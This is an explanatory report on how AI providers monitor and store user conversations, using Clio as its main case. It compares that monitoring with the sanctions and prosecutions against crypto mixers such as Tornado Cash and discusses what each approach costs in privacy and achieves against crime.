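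Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio sorted almost 20,000 synthetic conversations into broad topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked its results for 5,000 real conversations and found no group that revealed private data. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough for routine use, but a model has to read every conversation in the sample.

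Anthropic ran Clio with fewer protections for safety investigations. It dropped the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it let a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and removed them.

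The version that shows only summaries could have revealed a surge of interest in search keywords, but it would not have shown staff which accounts to ban. The group might also have included an honest marketing agency, since people can ask about the same topic for different reasons. Tamkin and colleagues said Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on Clio's groups. They also acknowledged that the tool was not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it detects patterns across many conversations.

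Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic has begun to let outsiders use it. In spring 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts. Anthropic excluded business customers' data and manually reviewed every summary before sharing it. It also commissioned a privacy audit, in which testers failed to identify any users.

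In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that this is conclusive. They attacked a local copy of Clio that held synthetic medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could recover that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers they gave were almost never wrong. They succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations. The experiment shows that several layers of automated redaction can fail together, though it does not show that anyone has extracted data from Anthropic's own system.

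Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker and that such systems need formal guarantees. Differential privacy, for example, sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees difficult to apply to detailed written summaries. Other researchers have since built Urania, a system with formal guarantees. But limiting what a result can reveal about one person also makes it less useful for finding one attacker.

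### What stored conversations cost users

A court can override a provider's promise to delete conversations after 30 days. In May 2025 the magistrate judge in the newspapers' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

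Stored conversations can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

Governments can demand records too. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant that used prompts to seek information about a ChatGPT user. The user, whom investigators suspected of running a child-abuse site, had described the prompts to an undercover agent. Few people would object to that search, but governments could demand the same kind of records when investigating protesters or women who had sought an abortion.

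A company may also sell its records when it fails. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI said the sale would include user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If the court approves the sale, a company that adult users did not choose will get their private chats.

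Users may not know which companies have their conversations. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. The requests included company documents, passwords and surveillance footage of a person whom the Chinese military was probably tracking. Anthropic's monitoring uncovered the practice, but it also let the company's investigators see information about people who had never agreed to use its service.

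Monitoring can expand in less visible ways. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* points out that a provider could use the same equipment for surveillance, and that users have no technical way to check what it looks for. OpenAI's abuse logs can include its classifiers' outputs as well as the conversations, so if a classifier wrongly flags a user, the logs may keep a record of it.

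### What the threat reports leave unknown

Outsiders can confirm parts of the providers' threat reports. Microsoft independently described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Journalists had already documented a commercial surveillance product much like one that Anthropic found a customer building. Some of the propaganda that Claude wrote is still visible on social media. This is good evidence that attackers use these models and that providers catch some of them.

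The evidence that providers need to store conversations is weaker. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that some data retention is necessary, but it does not test how many of those cases it would have found with classifiers and account data alone. It also has a commercial interest in catching distillation, because competitors can use the copied answers to build rival products. Anthropic argues that those products are also dangerous because its safeguards do not carry over to them.

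The reports also don't establish how much harm the bans prevented. The biology platform's operator returned within days, and the Alibaba-linked traffic moved to new accounts. A ban may still delay an attacker and cost them money.

Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases for publication and says they "aren't typical misuse". In a separate analysis, it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are also a subset of its bans, because it chose only accounts with enough detail to study.

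A detection rate is the number of abusers caught divided by the total number of abusers, including those the provider missed. If 1,000 accounts had been misusing Claude for cyberattacks, 832 bans would mean Anthropic caught 83% of them. If there had been 20,000, it would have caught about 4%. Anthropic cannot count abusers it has not noticed, and nobody outside the company knows the total either. The number of bans also does not show how many innocent users the same checks flagged, a problem banks know well from screening payments.

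Independent testers could run harmless imitations of known attacks and count how many the provider notices. They could then repeat the test with conversation storage switched off to measure how much storage helps detection. The results would apply only to attacks the testers know how to imitate, but they would help customers decide whether the added safety is worth the loss of privacy.

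## How crypto mixers work and what sanctions on them achieved

In 2022 the United States banned its citizens and companies from using two cryptocurrency mixers, which were private systems it could not monitor. Blockchains are public, so outside researchers could count deposits to the mixers before and after the ban, whereas AI companies hold most of the evidence about what their own monitoring achieves.

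### Mixing with and without an operator

A customer of a custodial mixer sends bitcoin to an operator and gives a new address for the payout. The operator later pays out the same amount, less a fee, from other customers' deposits. The operator can still match each payout to its deposit, and customers have to trust it not to reveal the match or keep the money.

American law treats such an operator as a money services business, which must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), keep records and report suspicious activity. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026), a report to Congress, an operator who followed these rules could give investigators customers' identities and transaction details that the blockchain does not show. Such a mixer would offer roughly the privacy of an ordinary AI service,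 hiding customers' activity from the public but not from the company. Some operators did not comply, and in 2020 FinCEN fined one mixer's owner $60 million.

A group of developers released Tornado Cash on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. It has no operator. Deposits sit in smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain and make transfers automatically. Each contract accepts one fixed amount, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. If people could deposit any sum, an observer could match a deposit of 3.72 ETH to a withdrawal of the same amount.

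When a user deposits 1 ETH, their computer picks two long random numbers, k and r. It puts both through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The result, C = H(k, r), is called a commitment because it ties the user to the two numbers without revealing them. The user sends C to the contract along with the ether and keeps k and r, which they will need to withdraw the money.

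The contract stores C in a Merkle tree. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. The tree makes it quick to prove that a deposit exists. With eight deposits, a user can compute the root from their own commitment and only three other hashes, one for each level. With 1,024 deposits, they need ten other hashes.

Withdrawing by revealing k and r would show everyone which deposit was the user's, so the user creates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the user knows a k and an r whose hash is in the tree, and that another string, N, is the hash of k alone. The contract checks the proof, which doesn't reveal the commitment it concerns, and pays 1 ETH to the address the user chose.

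N stops the user from withdrawing twice. The contract keeps a public list of every N it has accepted. The same k always produces the same N, so the contract would reject a second withdrawal that used the same k. Cryptographers call k a nullifier because publishing its hash uses up the deposit. Observers who see N on the list cannot tell which C it belongs to, because they know neither k nor r.

Transaction fees can still expose the user. Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, and a new address has no ether to pay it. Sending ether from the user's old address would link the two. The user can instead give the proof to a relayer, who submits it, pays the fee and keeps a small part of the withdrawal. In an example from *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), the relayer keeps 0.02 ETH and the user receives 0.98. The relayer cannot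 redirect the money because the proof fixes the recipient's address.

How well this hides someone depends on the anonymity set, the group of people who might have made a given withdrawal. Suppose five people each deposit 1 ETH and four of them withdraw, so one deposit is left and nobody can tell whose it is. An employee then deposits 1 ETH of salary and immediately withdraws it to a new address to pay a clinic. Just before that withdrawal the pool held two deposits, one of them the employee's, so an employer who guessed that the employee had paid the clinic would have an even chance of being right. If the employee had waited until eight more people had deposited, the pool would have held ten deposits and the chance would have been one in ten.

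This assumes that every deposit is equally likely to be the source of a given withdrawal, but users often make the source easier to guess. Some withdraw to the address they deposited from, which rules out their deposits as the source of other withdrawals and leaves everyone else a smaller group to hide in. Large sums are also hard to hide, because someone who makes 90 of the 100 deposits in a pool has only 10 deposits from other people to hide among.

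### The sanctions in court

The U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. On May 6, 2022, it added its first mixer, Blender.io, a custodial service that had handled more than $500 million in bitcoin since 2017. The Treasury said that the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea, had put over $20.5 million through it. The money was part of the almost $620 million the group had stolen in March 2022 from a project linked to the online game Axie Infinity.

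OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list on August 8, 2022. According to the U.S. Treasury (2022), people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million that the Lazarus Group had stolen. The announcement lists another $104 million from two later thefts, which brings the itemized sums to about 8% of the $7 billion. It does not give the source of the rest, so the total may include lawful mixing.

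The government had serious reasons to act. North Korea sent more than 65% of its stolen cryptocurrency through mixers in 2021, up from 21% in 2019, and the proceeds help pay for its nuclear weapons and missiles. Those figures come from Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, the later appeals ruling against the sanctions. Tornado Cash's founders had added a sanctions check to their website, but the U.S. Treasury (2023) said they knew it would be easy to evade. Anyone could skip the website and send instructions directly to the contracts.

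Police can shut down a mixer that has an operator. OFAC sanctioned Sinbad, another custodial mixer, in November 2023, and European authorities seized its servers around the same time, according to the law firm Proskauer. Tornado Cash's pools had no servers to seize. Its developers could at first alter the pool contracts, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could change, remove or switch off the contracts.

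Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over the sanctions. A federal court in Texas ruled against them in August 2023, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on November 26, 2024. The sanctions relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judge Willett, writing for a three-judge panel, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others from what they own. Because nobody can exclude anyone from an immutable contract, he concluded that it is not property and that OFAC could not block it.

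The Treasury argued that its regulations count contracts and services as property. Willett wrote that a contract needs at least two parties, and that an immutable smart contract has nobody on the other side. The Texas court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett rejected the comparison because a vending machine's owner can unplug it, but nobody could shut down the pools. He also wrote that the code was only a tool and not a service, because a service involves human effort.

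The ruling was narrow. The judges did not decide whether OFAC could treat Tornado Cash as an organisation, and they distinguished the pools from contracts that someone still controlled, such as the relayer register. They acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving such technology beyond OFAC's reach, but said Congress would have to change the law.

A company that offers confidential AI inference would gain little from this reasoning, because it owns or rents the machines and can turn them off, as the owner of a vending machine can. An open-weight model is a closer comparison, because its developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

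OFAC (2025) removed Tornado Cash from its list on March 21, 2025, after more than two and a half years, but kept one individual on it, the developer Roman Semenov (DeFi Education Fund, *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*). The Treasury argued that the removal gave the six users everything they were entitled to and made the case moot. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the users still wanted a judgment. A federal judge later held the designation unlawful (Keely, 2025, *Crypto Group, Treasury Drop 11th Circ. Tornado Cash Case*).

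Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank, lost a separate challenge in Florida in 2023. On July 3, 2025, an appeals court set that ruling aside after both sides agreed to end the case. It was the last remaining lawsuit over the designation, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. The sanctions on Tornado Cash therefore failed in court, but they had been in force long enough for researchers to measure their effects.

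### What happened to the pools

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) measured activity in Tornado Cash's four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared weekly averages before and after the sanctions. Their study, *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, is a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

| Weekly average | Before August 8, 2022 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
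| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Activity fell immediately. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. TORN, a token whose holders can vote on some of the project's features, lost about 60% of its market value within days.

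The sanctions are by far the most likely cause of the initial drop because it was so sudden, but it is less certain how much they contributed to the difference over the following sixteen months. Cryptocurrency prices also crashed in 2022, and the earlier averages include the boom of 2021. The researchers adjusted for prices when they studied the token but not when they counted deposits, and they did not compare Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that had not been sanctioned.

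*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) estimates that daily deposits fell by about 83% after the sanctions. Between August 9 and October 1, 2022, 487 addresses still deposited a total of 47,057 ETH, then worth about $63 million. That is an average of almost $130,000 per address, so some of the remaining users were moving large sums.

Much of the money also stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that the average number of deposits waiting in the 0.1, 1 and 10 ETH pools was higher after the sanctions than before, although the earlier average includes the months when the pools were new and nearly empty, which makes the increase look larger. Even so, users willing to wait could still hide among many other depositors. About 297 new addresses made deposits in an average week before the sanctions, and it took more than four weeks for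 that many to do so afterwards.

People laundering large sums probably lost the most anonymity. A thief can hide 10,000 ETH with 100 deposits in the 100 ETH pool, but would need 10,000 deposits in the 1 ETH pool. After the sanctions, the 100 ETH pool received an average of 164 fewer deposits per week. It was also the only pool that held fewer deposits than before, though the drop was just 43.

Cristodaro and colleagues extended the count to June 2025 and to two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. They report that activity on all three blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month, and that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues, however, found that balances had largely recovered by the end of 2023.

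The Zurich researchers' totals suggest that the pools lost much less. By June 2025 they had counted 40,088 deposits into the 100 ETH pool and 38,794 withdrawals, which leaves 1,294 deposits, or 129,400 ETH. Including the smaller pools brings the total to about 148,000 ETH, compared with the roughly 200,000 ETH they say the pools held before the sanctions. Their pre-sanctions baseline for deposits also looks too high. They give an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before August 2022, which would add up to over 500,000 by then, but they counted only 201,751 up to June 2025.

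Cristodaro and colleagues saw no clear rebound in Tornado Cash's use in the three months after it was taken off the sanctions list, although their abstract mentions a partial recovery. Former users may have distrusted the change of policy or settled on other tools.

### The companies that process transactions

Nobody could switch off the contracts, but a transaction takes effect only when someone adds it to the blockchain. On Ethereum, specialised firms called builders usually assemble transactions into blocks, and a randomly chosen participant, the proposer, then picks one to add. If every builder left out Tornado Cash transactions, the pools would be much harder to use.

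Soon after the designation, Ethermine, which ran part of Ethereum's processing at the time, stopped handling Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals. But several large builders continued to include them, and the share of blocks containing them generally rose from September 2022. That changed when the Texas court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023. Brownworth and colleagues found that by the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun to leave out Tornado Cash transactions. Titan Builder then handled nearly all such transactions processed by the large builders they studied.

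The timing suggests that many builders had been waiting to learn what the law required. The researchers avoid calling the builders compliant, because OFAC's rules bind mainly Americans and much of Ethereum's processing may take place outside the United States. Their data end in December 2023, before the appeals court reversed the Texas ruling, so the data cannot show whether builders changed their behavior again after the reversal.

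By contrast, the two largest proposers, which together added about 40% of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog. Money was not the motive, since those blocks paid fees 15–23% lower than others. The researchers concluded that these proposers resisted censorship on principle.

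A system that nobody can switch off may therefore still depend on a few companies that can refuse to serve it. Confidential AI services also rely on outside companies. WhatsApp's service needs Fastly to hide users' IP addresses and Cloudflare to keep its log, and either company might withdraw if a court ruled against the service.

### What lawful users lost

The people who sued had ordinary reasons for using Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift and target him. Kevin Vitale started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address. Nate Welch wanted to avoid harassment.

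After the sanctions, Americans with money in the pools had to ask OFAC for a licence to withdraw it, but North Korean hackers could still withdraw theirs because the contracts pay anyone with a valid proof. Willett pointed out that the sanctions might also make some users legally liable for payments they never asked for, since anyone can send ether through Tornado Cash to any address and the recipient cannot refuse it.

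The number of lawful users is hard to estimate. Willett cites a figure of nearly a quarter for the share of money sent to mixers in 2022 that had links to money laundering. Investigators will have missed some criminal deposits, so not all of the remaining three quarters was lawful. But if the figure is even roughly right, the ban affected a large amount of lawful activity.

In 2022, the U.S. Treasury wrote that the "purported purpose" of mixers was to increase privacy. In its March 2026 report, however, it accepted that lawful users may want to keep their wealth, business payments or charitable donations off a public ledger. It added that more people may want mixers to hide their spending habits as cryptocurrency payments become common.

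### Where the stolen money went

Thieves who lose one mixer can move to another. When OFAC sanctioned Sinbad in 2023, it said industry experts believed the mixer was Blender's successor, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Researchers at Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, believed Sinbad was Blender relaunched, Blockworks reported in *Treasury sanctions crypto mixer Sinbad after money laundering accusations*. North Korea's Lazarus Group used Sinbad to launder a significant part of the $100 million it stole from Atomic Wallet customers in June 2023. If Elliptic was right, the group was using the same service a year after OFAC had sanctioned it as Blender.

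There is less evidence that Tornado Cash's users moved to similar programs. A smaller rival was almost idle in July 2022, and its activity barely increased in August.

Launderers can also use bridges, services that let people exchange cryptocurrency on one blockchain for cryptocurrency on another. Investigators then have to follow the money across two ledgers. Since May 2020, more than 50 bridges have received about $1.6 billion from mixers, according to the U.S. Treasury's March 2026 report. Over $900 million of this went to one bridge, which had faced criticism for failing to stop North Korea from laundering the proceeds of a theft. The report doesn't name the bridge or the theft.

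These figures do not show that launderers gave up mixers for bridges, because the money passed through a mixer and then a bridge. Evidence of displacement would be less stolen money going through mixers and more going straight to bridges over time. The Treasury gives only one total for almost six years, so its figures cannot show either change.

The report also describes North Korean hackers still using mixers. They swap stolen tokens for other currencies, mix them and collect them in wallets they control. Later they mix, bridge and swap the money again before cashing out.

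In February 2025, while Tornado Cash was still under sanctions, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in the largest crypto theft so far. That was worth more than 500,000 ETH at the time, over three times what Tornado Cash's four ether pools held that June. Thieves who put it all through those pools would have been hiding mostly among their own deposits, so they would have had good reason to use other routes even without the sanctions. The sanctions may, however, have helped keep the pools small.

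Between January 2024 and September 2025, North Korea stole at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency. The sanctions did not stop the thefts, but their purpose was to make laundering harder. They may have forced the hackers to take more steps, accept higher losses or leave more money where the authorities could freeze it. A test would compare the share of stolen money that North Korea spent before and after the sanctions. Neither the Treasury's report nor the studies of Tornado Cash measure this.

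### Reporting mixer use instead of banning it

A government can also leave mixers legal and make other businesses report the people who use them. In October 2023, FinCEN proposed a rule that would have required banks, exchanges and other financial institutions to record transactions involving mixers and report them to FinCEN.

The rule would have avoided the problem that defeated the sanctions, because it would have placed the reporting duty on financial institutions whether or not anyone owned or controlled the mixer. A thief could still have mixed stolen ether, but an exchange would have had to report the money when the thief tried to turn it into dollars.

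Lawful users would have kept their payments hidden from employers and strangers, but the government would have learned who they were. Someone who mixed part of their salary before giving to a clinic could have appeared in the same reports as a North Korean hacker. The reports might not have named the clinic, since a mixer also hides the recipient from the exchange, but they would still have cast suspicion on the customer.

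In July 2025, a presidential working group recommended that the Treasury consider next steps for the proposal, balancing the risk of crime against privacy and the burden on businesses. FinCEN (2026) withdrew it on October 5, 2026, saying it had considered public comments and was acting as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows how many launderers it would have caught or how many lawful users it would have exposed.

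Custodial mixers still have to follow the rules for money services businesses. An immutable contract has no operator who could comply, and American prosecutors have instead charged people who helped create one, including Tornado Cash's co-founder Roman Storm.

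## When building a private system becomes a crime

In August 2025 a federal jury in Manhattan convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, even though he never held the money that people put into Tornado Cash and, from 2020 on, could not have stopped a withdrawal from its pools. The jurors deadlocked on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The court has set a retrial for April 26, 2027, and has not yet ruled on Storm's motion for acquittal.

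### What prosecutors have to prove

American law makes it a crime to knowingly run an unlicensed money transmitting business, punishable by up to five years in prison. A business can break this law by operating without a required state licence, by failing to register with FinCEN, or by transmitting money that the defendant knows came from a crime or is meant for one. Prosecutors dropped the registration theory against Storm in May 2025. They then had to show that he knew Tornado Cash was moving criminals' money.

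Money laundering carries up to 20 years in prison and is harder to prove. The defendant must know that the money comes from crime, and must also either intend to promote crime or know that the transaction is meant to hide the money's source. A conspiracy charge also requires an agreement with someone else to commit the offence. A juror could therefore believe that Storm knew about the thieves but doubt that he had agreed to help them launder the money. The split verdict is consistent with this explanation, but the jurors may have had other reasons.

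Control over the money is the most disputed element, but it raises little difficulty when the operator handles the funds. In *United States v. Goklu*, Judge Park upheld the conviction of a man who had exchanged bitcoin for cash with an undercover officer. *United States v. Harmon*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned Helix, a custodial mixer whose owner later received the $60 million fine from FinCEN.

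Storm's lawyers argued that someone who never controls money cannot transmit it. FinCEN's 2019 guidance gave them some support, because it distinguishes people who supply anonymising software from those who accept and pass on funds. The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, rejected the argument in September 2024, holding that the criminal statute does not require control. An appeals court could still disagree.

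### Bitcoin Fog and Samourai Wallet

Roman Sterlingov's case is closest to an ordinary money laundering prosecution. His mixer, Bitcoin Fog, was custodial. According to government figures reported by The Rage, it processed about $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million related to darknet markets such as Silk Road. A jury convicted him in 2024, and he received 150 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*.

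Sterlingov denied that he ran the service, so the trial was largely about whether he did and whether investigators had traced the bitcoin reliably. His appeal focused on whether prosecutors could try him in Washington. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction, finding enough connection to the city and sufficiently reliable forensic evidence, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The decision strengthens the government's position against custodial mixers, but it does little to clarify a developer's legal duties when users keep control of their own money.

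Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin app run by Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, raised that question more directly. Its mixing service combined several users' coins in one transaction. Users held the keys to their own coins throughout, but Samourai's server coordinated each mix and the company charged a fee. In August 2023 FinCEN staff told prosecutors that Samourai's lack of custody over users' coins suggested it was not a money services business. Prosecutors charged both men the following year, and the defence learned of the conversation only in 2025.

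Prosecutors had unusually direct evidence of what the two men knew. According to the Justice Department, Rodriguez had described mixing as money laundering for bitcoin in a private message, and Hill had promoted the service on a darknet forum. In July 2025 both pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a business that transmitted money they knew to be criminal, and prosecutors dropped the laundering charge. Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison and Hill to four. That December, President Trump said he would look at a pardon for Rodriguez. Because of the pleas, no jury or appeals court decided whether coordinating other people's transactions counts as transmitting money.

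### The Dutch case against Alexey Pertsev

In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, another of Tornado Cash's three founders, to 64 months in prison for laundering 535,809 ETH, worth about $1.2 billion, from 36 hacks (Court of East Brabant, 2024). Under Dutch law, possessing or transferring criminal property requires some control over it, but concealing its origin does not. The court could therefore convict him while accepting that Tornado Cash was non-custodial.

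Pertsev's lawyers argued that the users did the laundering and the program was only their tool. The judges replied that the program itself broke the link between deposit and withdrawal, and they held its founders responsible because it worked as they had designed it. Pertsev also said he had no technical means of preventing abuse. The court answered that he should have built them in if he had wanted them, according to the Dutch judiciary's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*. In the American sanctions case, by contrast, the users won partly because nobody could control the pools, although that court was interpreting a law about property, not deciding anyone's guilt.

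The founders had announced in December 2020 that holders of the TORN token would govern the project. The Court of East Brabant found that little had changed. The three founders and a couple of investors received 30% of the 10 million tokens, few people voted, and the founders' team sometimes made changes without consulting the token holders. The tokens also gave Pertsev a financial interest in other people using the service.

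The Dutch court applied a standard called conditional intent, which required only that Pertsev knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the ether came from crime. The judges pointed to official warnings about mixers dating back to 2014, but they also had evidence about particular thefts. The founders discussed the Axie Infinity hack in a chat before almost $450 million of the proceeds went through Tornado Cash. Police and private companies wrote to Pertsev for help recovering stolen ether, and the founders drafted a standard reply saying they could do nothing. Pertsev kept developing the software until his arrest in August 2022.

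Tornado Cash had two safeguards. From June 2020, users could produce a record linking their withdrawal to its deposit, for instance to satisfy an exchange. The court gave Pertsev no credit for this because the record was optional, so thieves could choose not to produce one. In April 2022 the team added a sanctions check to the website, although Pertsev admitted he had known beforehand that it would not stop hackers.

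The court is less convincing when it describes the tool as inherently intended for criminals. By the court's broadest count, stolen ether came to $2.2 billion, or almost 30% of all ether deposited. Other crimes would raise the share, but the court did not show that they made up most of the rest. These figures imply total deposits of roughly $7.5 billion, so the U.S. Treasury seems to have counted nearly every deposit as laundering when it claimed that people had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion.

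Hertoghs Advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024), an article by a Dutch law firm, raises a different objection, about what Pertsev knew when he did each thing and how specific that knowledge had to be. According to Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, the firm concluded that the court had not answered these questions adequately. Someone who writes a program in 2019 cannot know about a theft in 2022, so it matters greatly whether the offence lies in the original design or in the later work on it.

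Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues that a developer should not be responsible forever for what strangers do with code nobody can change, and compares him to a carmaker whose car is used in a getaway. The comparison is weaker for the years when he was still improving the service and knew about the thefts. The court has not announced a hearing date, but the moderator of a panel with de Boer hoped it would be in 2027, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026).

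The appeal may also depend on the website, the part of Tornado Cash the founders could still change. Prosecutors said most transactions went through it. According to one attendee's account of a hearing, reported in *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025), the prosecutors' evidence came from 123 records of a single relayer's activity over one week. The defence says this sample is too small to show that criminals used the website. Even criminals who did use it could have gone directly to the contracts instead.

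### The facts that mattered

| | Bitcoin Fog | Samourai Wallet | Tornado Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Operator held the bitcoin | Users held their own keys | Contracts held the ether; founders could not move it |
| Income | Fees from customers | Fees from customers | Founders held tokens whose value depended partly on use |
| Control during use | Complete | Ran the server that coordinated mixes | Could change the website but not the pools |
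| Appeal to criminals | Many darknet customers | Promotion on a darknet forum | Public promotion of anonymity; founders knew of thefts |
| Safeguards | No effective checks | No checks on the source of coins | Voluntary record and a sanctions check that was easy to evade |
| Result | Conviction upheld on appeal | Two guilty pleas | Storm convicted on one count of three; Pertsev convicted and appealing |

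Custody of users' funds made conviction easier but was not essential. In all three cases, the defendants kept running or improving the service while criminals used it, and had some way of making money from that use. None of the cases involved a developer who published a program, earned nothing from it and then left it alone, so they are weak evidence that writing privacy software is itself a crime.

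### American policy since 2025

The Justice Department has moved towards that distinction. In an April 2025 memo, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers and other crypto services for what their users did or for unwitting breaches of regulations. The memo still allowed cases against defendants who knowingly moved criminal money, and Storm's trial went ahead three months later.

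Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, who then led the department's criminal division, said that merely writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money if the software was truly decentralised, only automated transactions between users, and gave no third party custody and control of their assets. Prosecutors could still bring other charges with evidence of criminal intent. The policy does not bind judges, a later administration can withdraw it, and it has not ended the case against Storm.

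A statute would give developers firmer protection. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill with protections for developers who do not control users' funds. In January 2026 Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a separate bill, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, under which such developers would not count as money transmitters. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee objected that such a provision would weaken the law prosecutors use against unlicensed money transmission. A clear rule about control would protect honest programmers from prosecution for a stranger's theft, but its main drawback is that dishonest programmers could design laundering services around it.

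None of these bills would protect an AI provider, since they concern people who build tools for moving cryptocurrency.

### What an AI provider can be said to know

No court has ruled on whether an AI provider is criminally liable for misuse that its system's design kept it from seeing. American prosecutors would also have no equivalent of the money transmission law, because running a model does not require a federal licence. They would usually have to prove, then, that the provider joined in a user's crime or intentionally helped with it.

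A company rarely commits a crime just by knowing that some of its customers are criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil suit over a terrorist attack in Istanbul, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided the attack merely by failing to remove the Islamic State's supporters, even though they knew the group used their platforms. Similarly, an AI company that publishes reports about attackers using its models knows that misuse happens, but that knowledge does not make it a partner in each attack.

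Courts can treat a defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact as having known it. The Supreme Court set out the test for this, called wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

A provider that offers confidential inference to hospitals would probably not meet this test. It has no reason to think any particular hospital is planning a crime, and it seals the prompts to protect patients. But if the police warn the provider that one customer is preparing a ransomware attack, and the provider responds by moving that customer to a service whose prompts it cannot read, a jury could find both parts of the test satisfied.

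Confidential hardware also hides only the content of a conversation. Storm and Pertsev learned about thefts from news reports, victims and the police, and an AI provider can receive the same kinds of warnings. The provider has no public ledger to check them against, so it may be less certain than Tornado Cash's founders were. But it can usually close a named customer's account, which the founders could not do.

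The case of Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones, suggests that marketing would matter a lot. Its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, was sentenced to nine years in an American prison in 2019 after admitting that he had led a criminal enterprise that helped drug traffickers. Many companies sell encryption lawfully, but Ramos had knowingly supplied it to traffickers. An AI provider that advertised a sealed model to people whom other companies had banned would invite the inference that it, too, was knowingly helping criminals.

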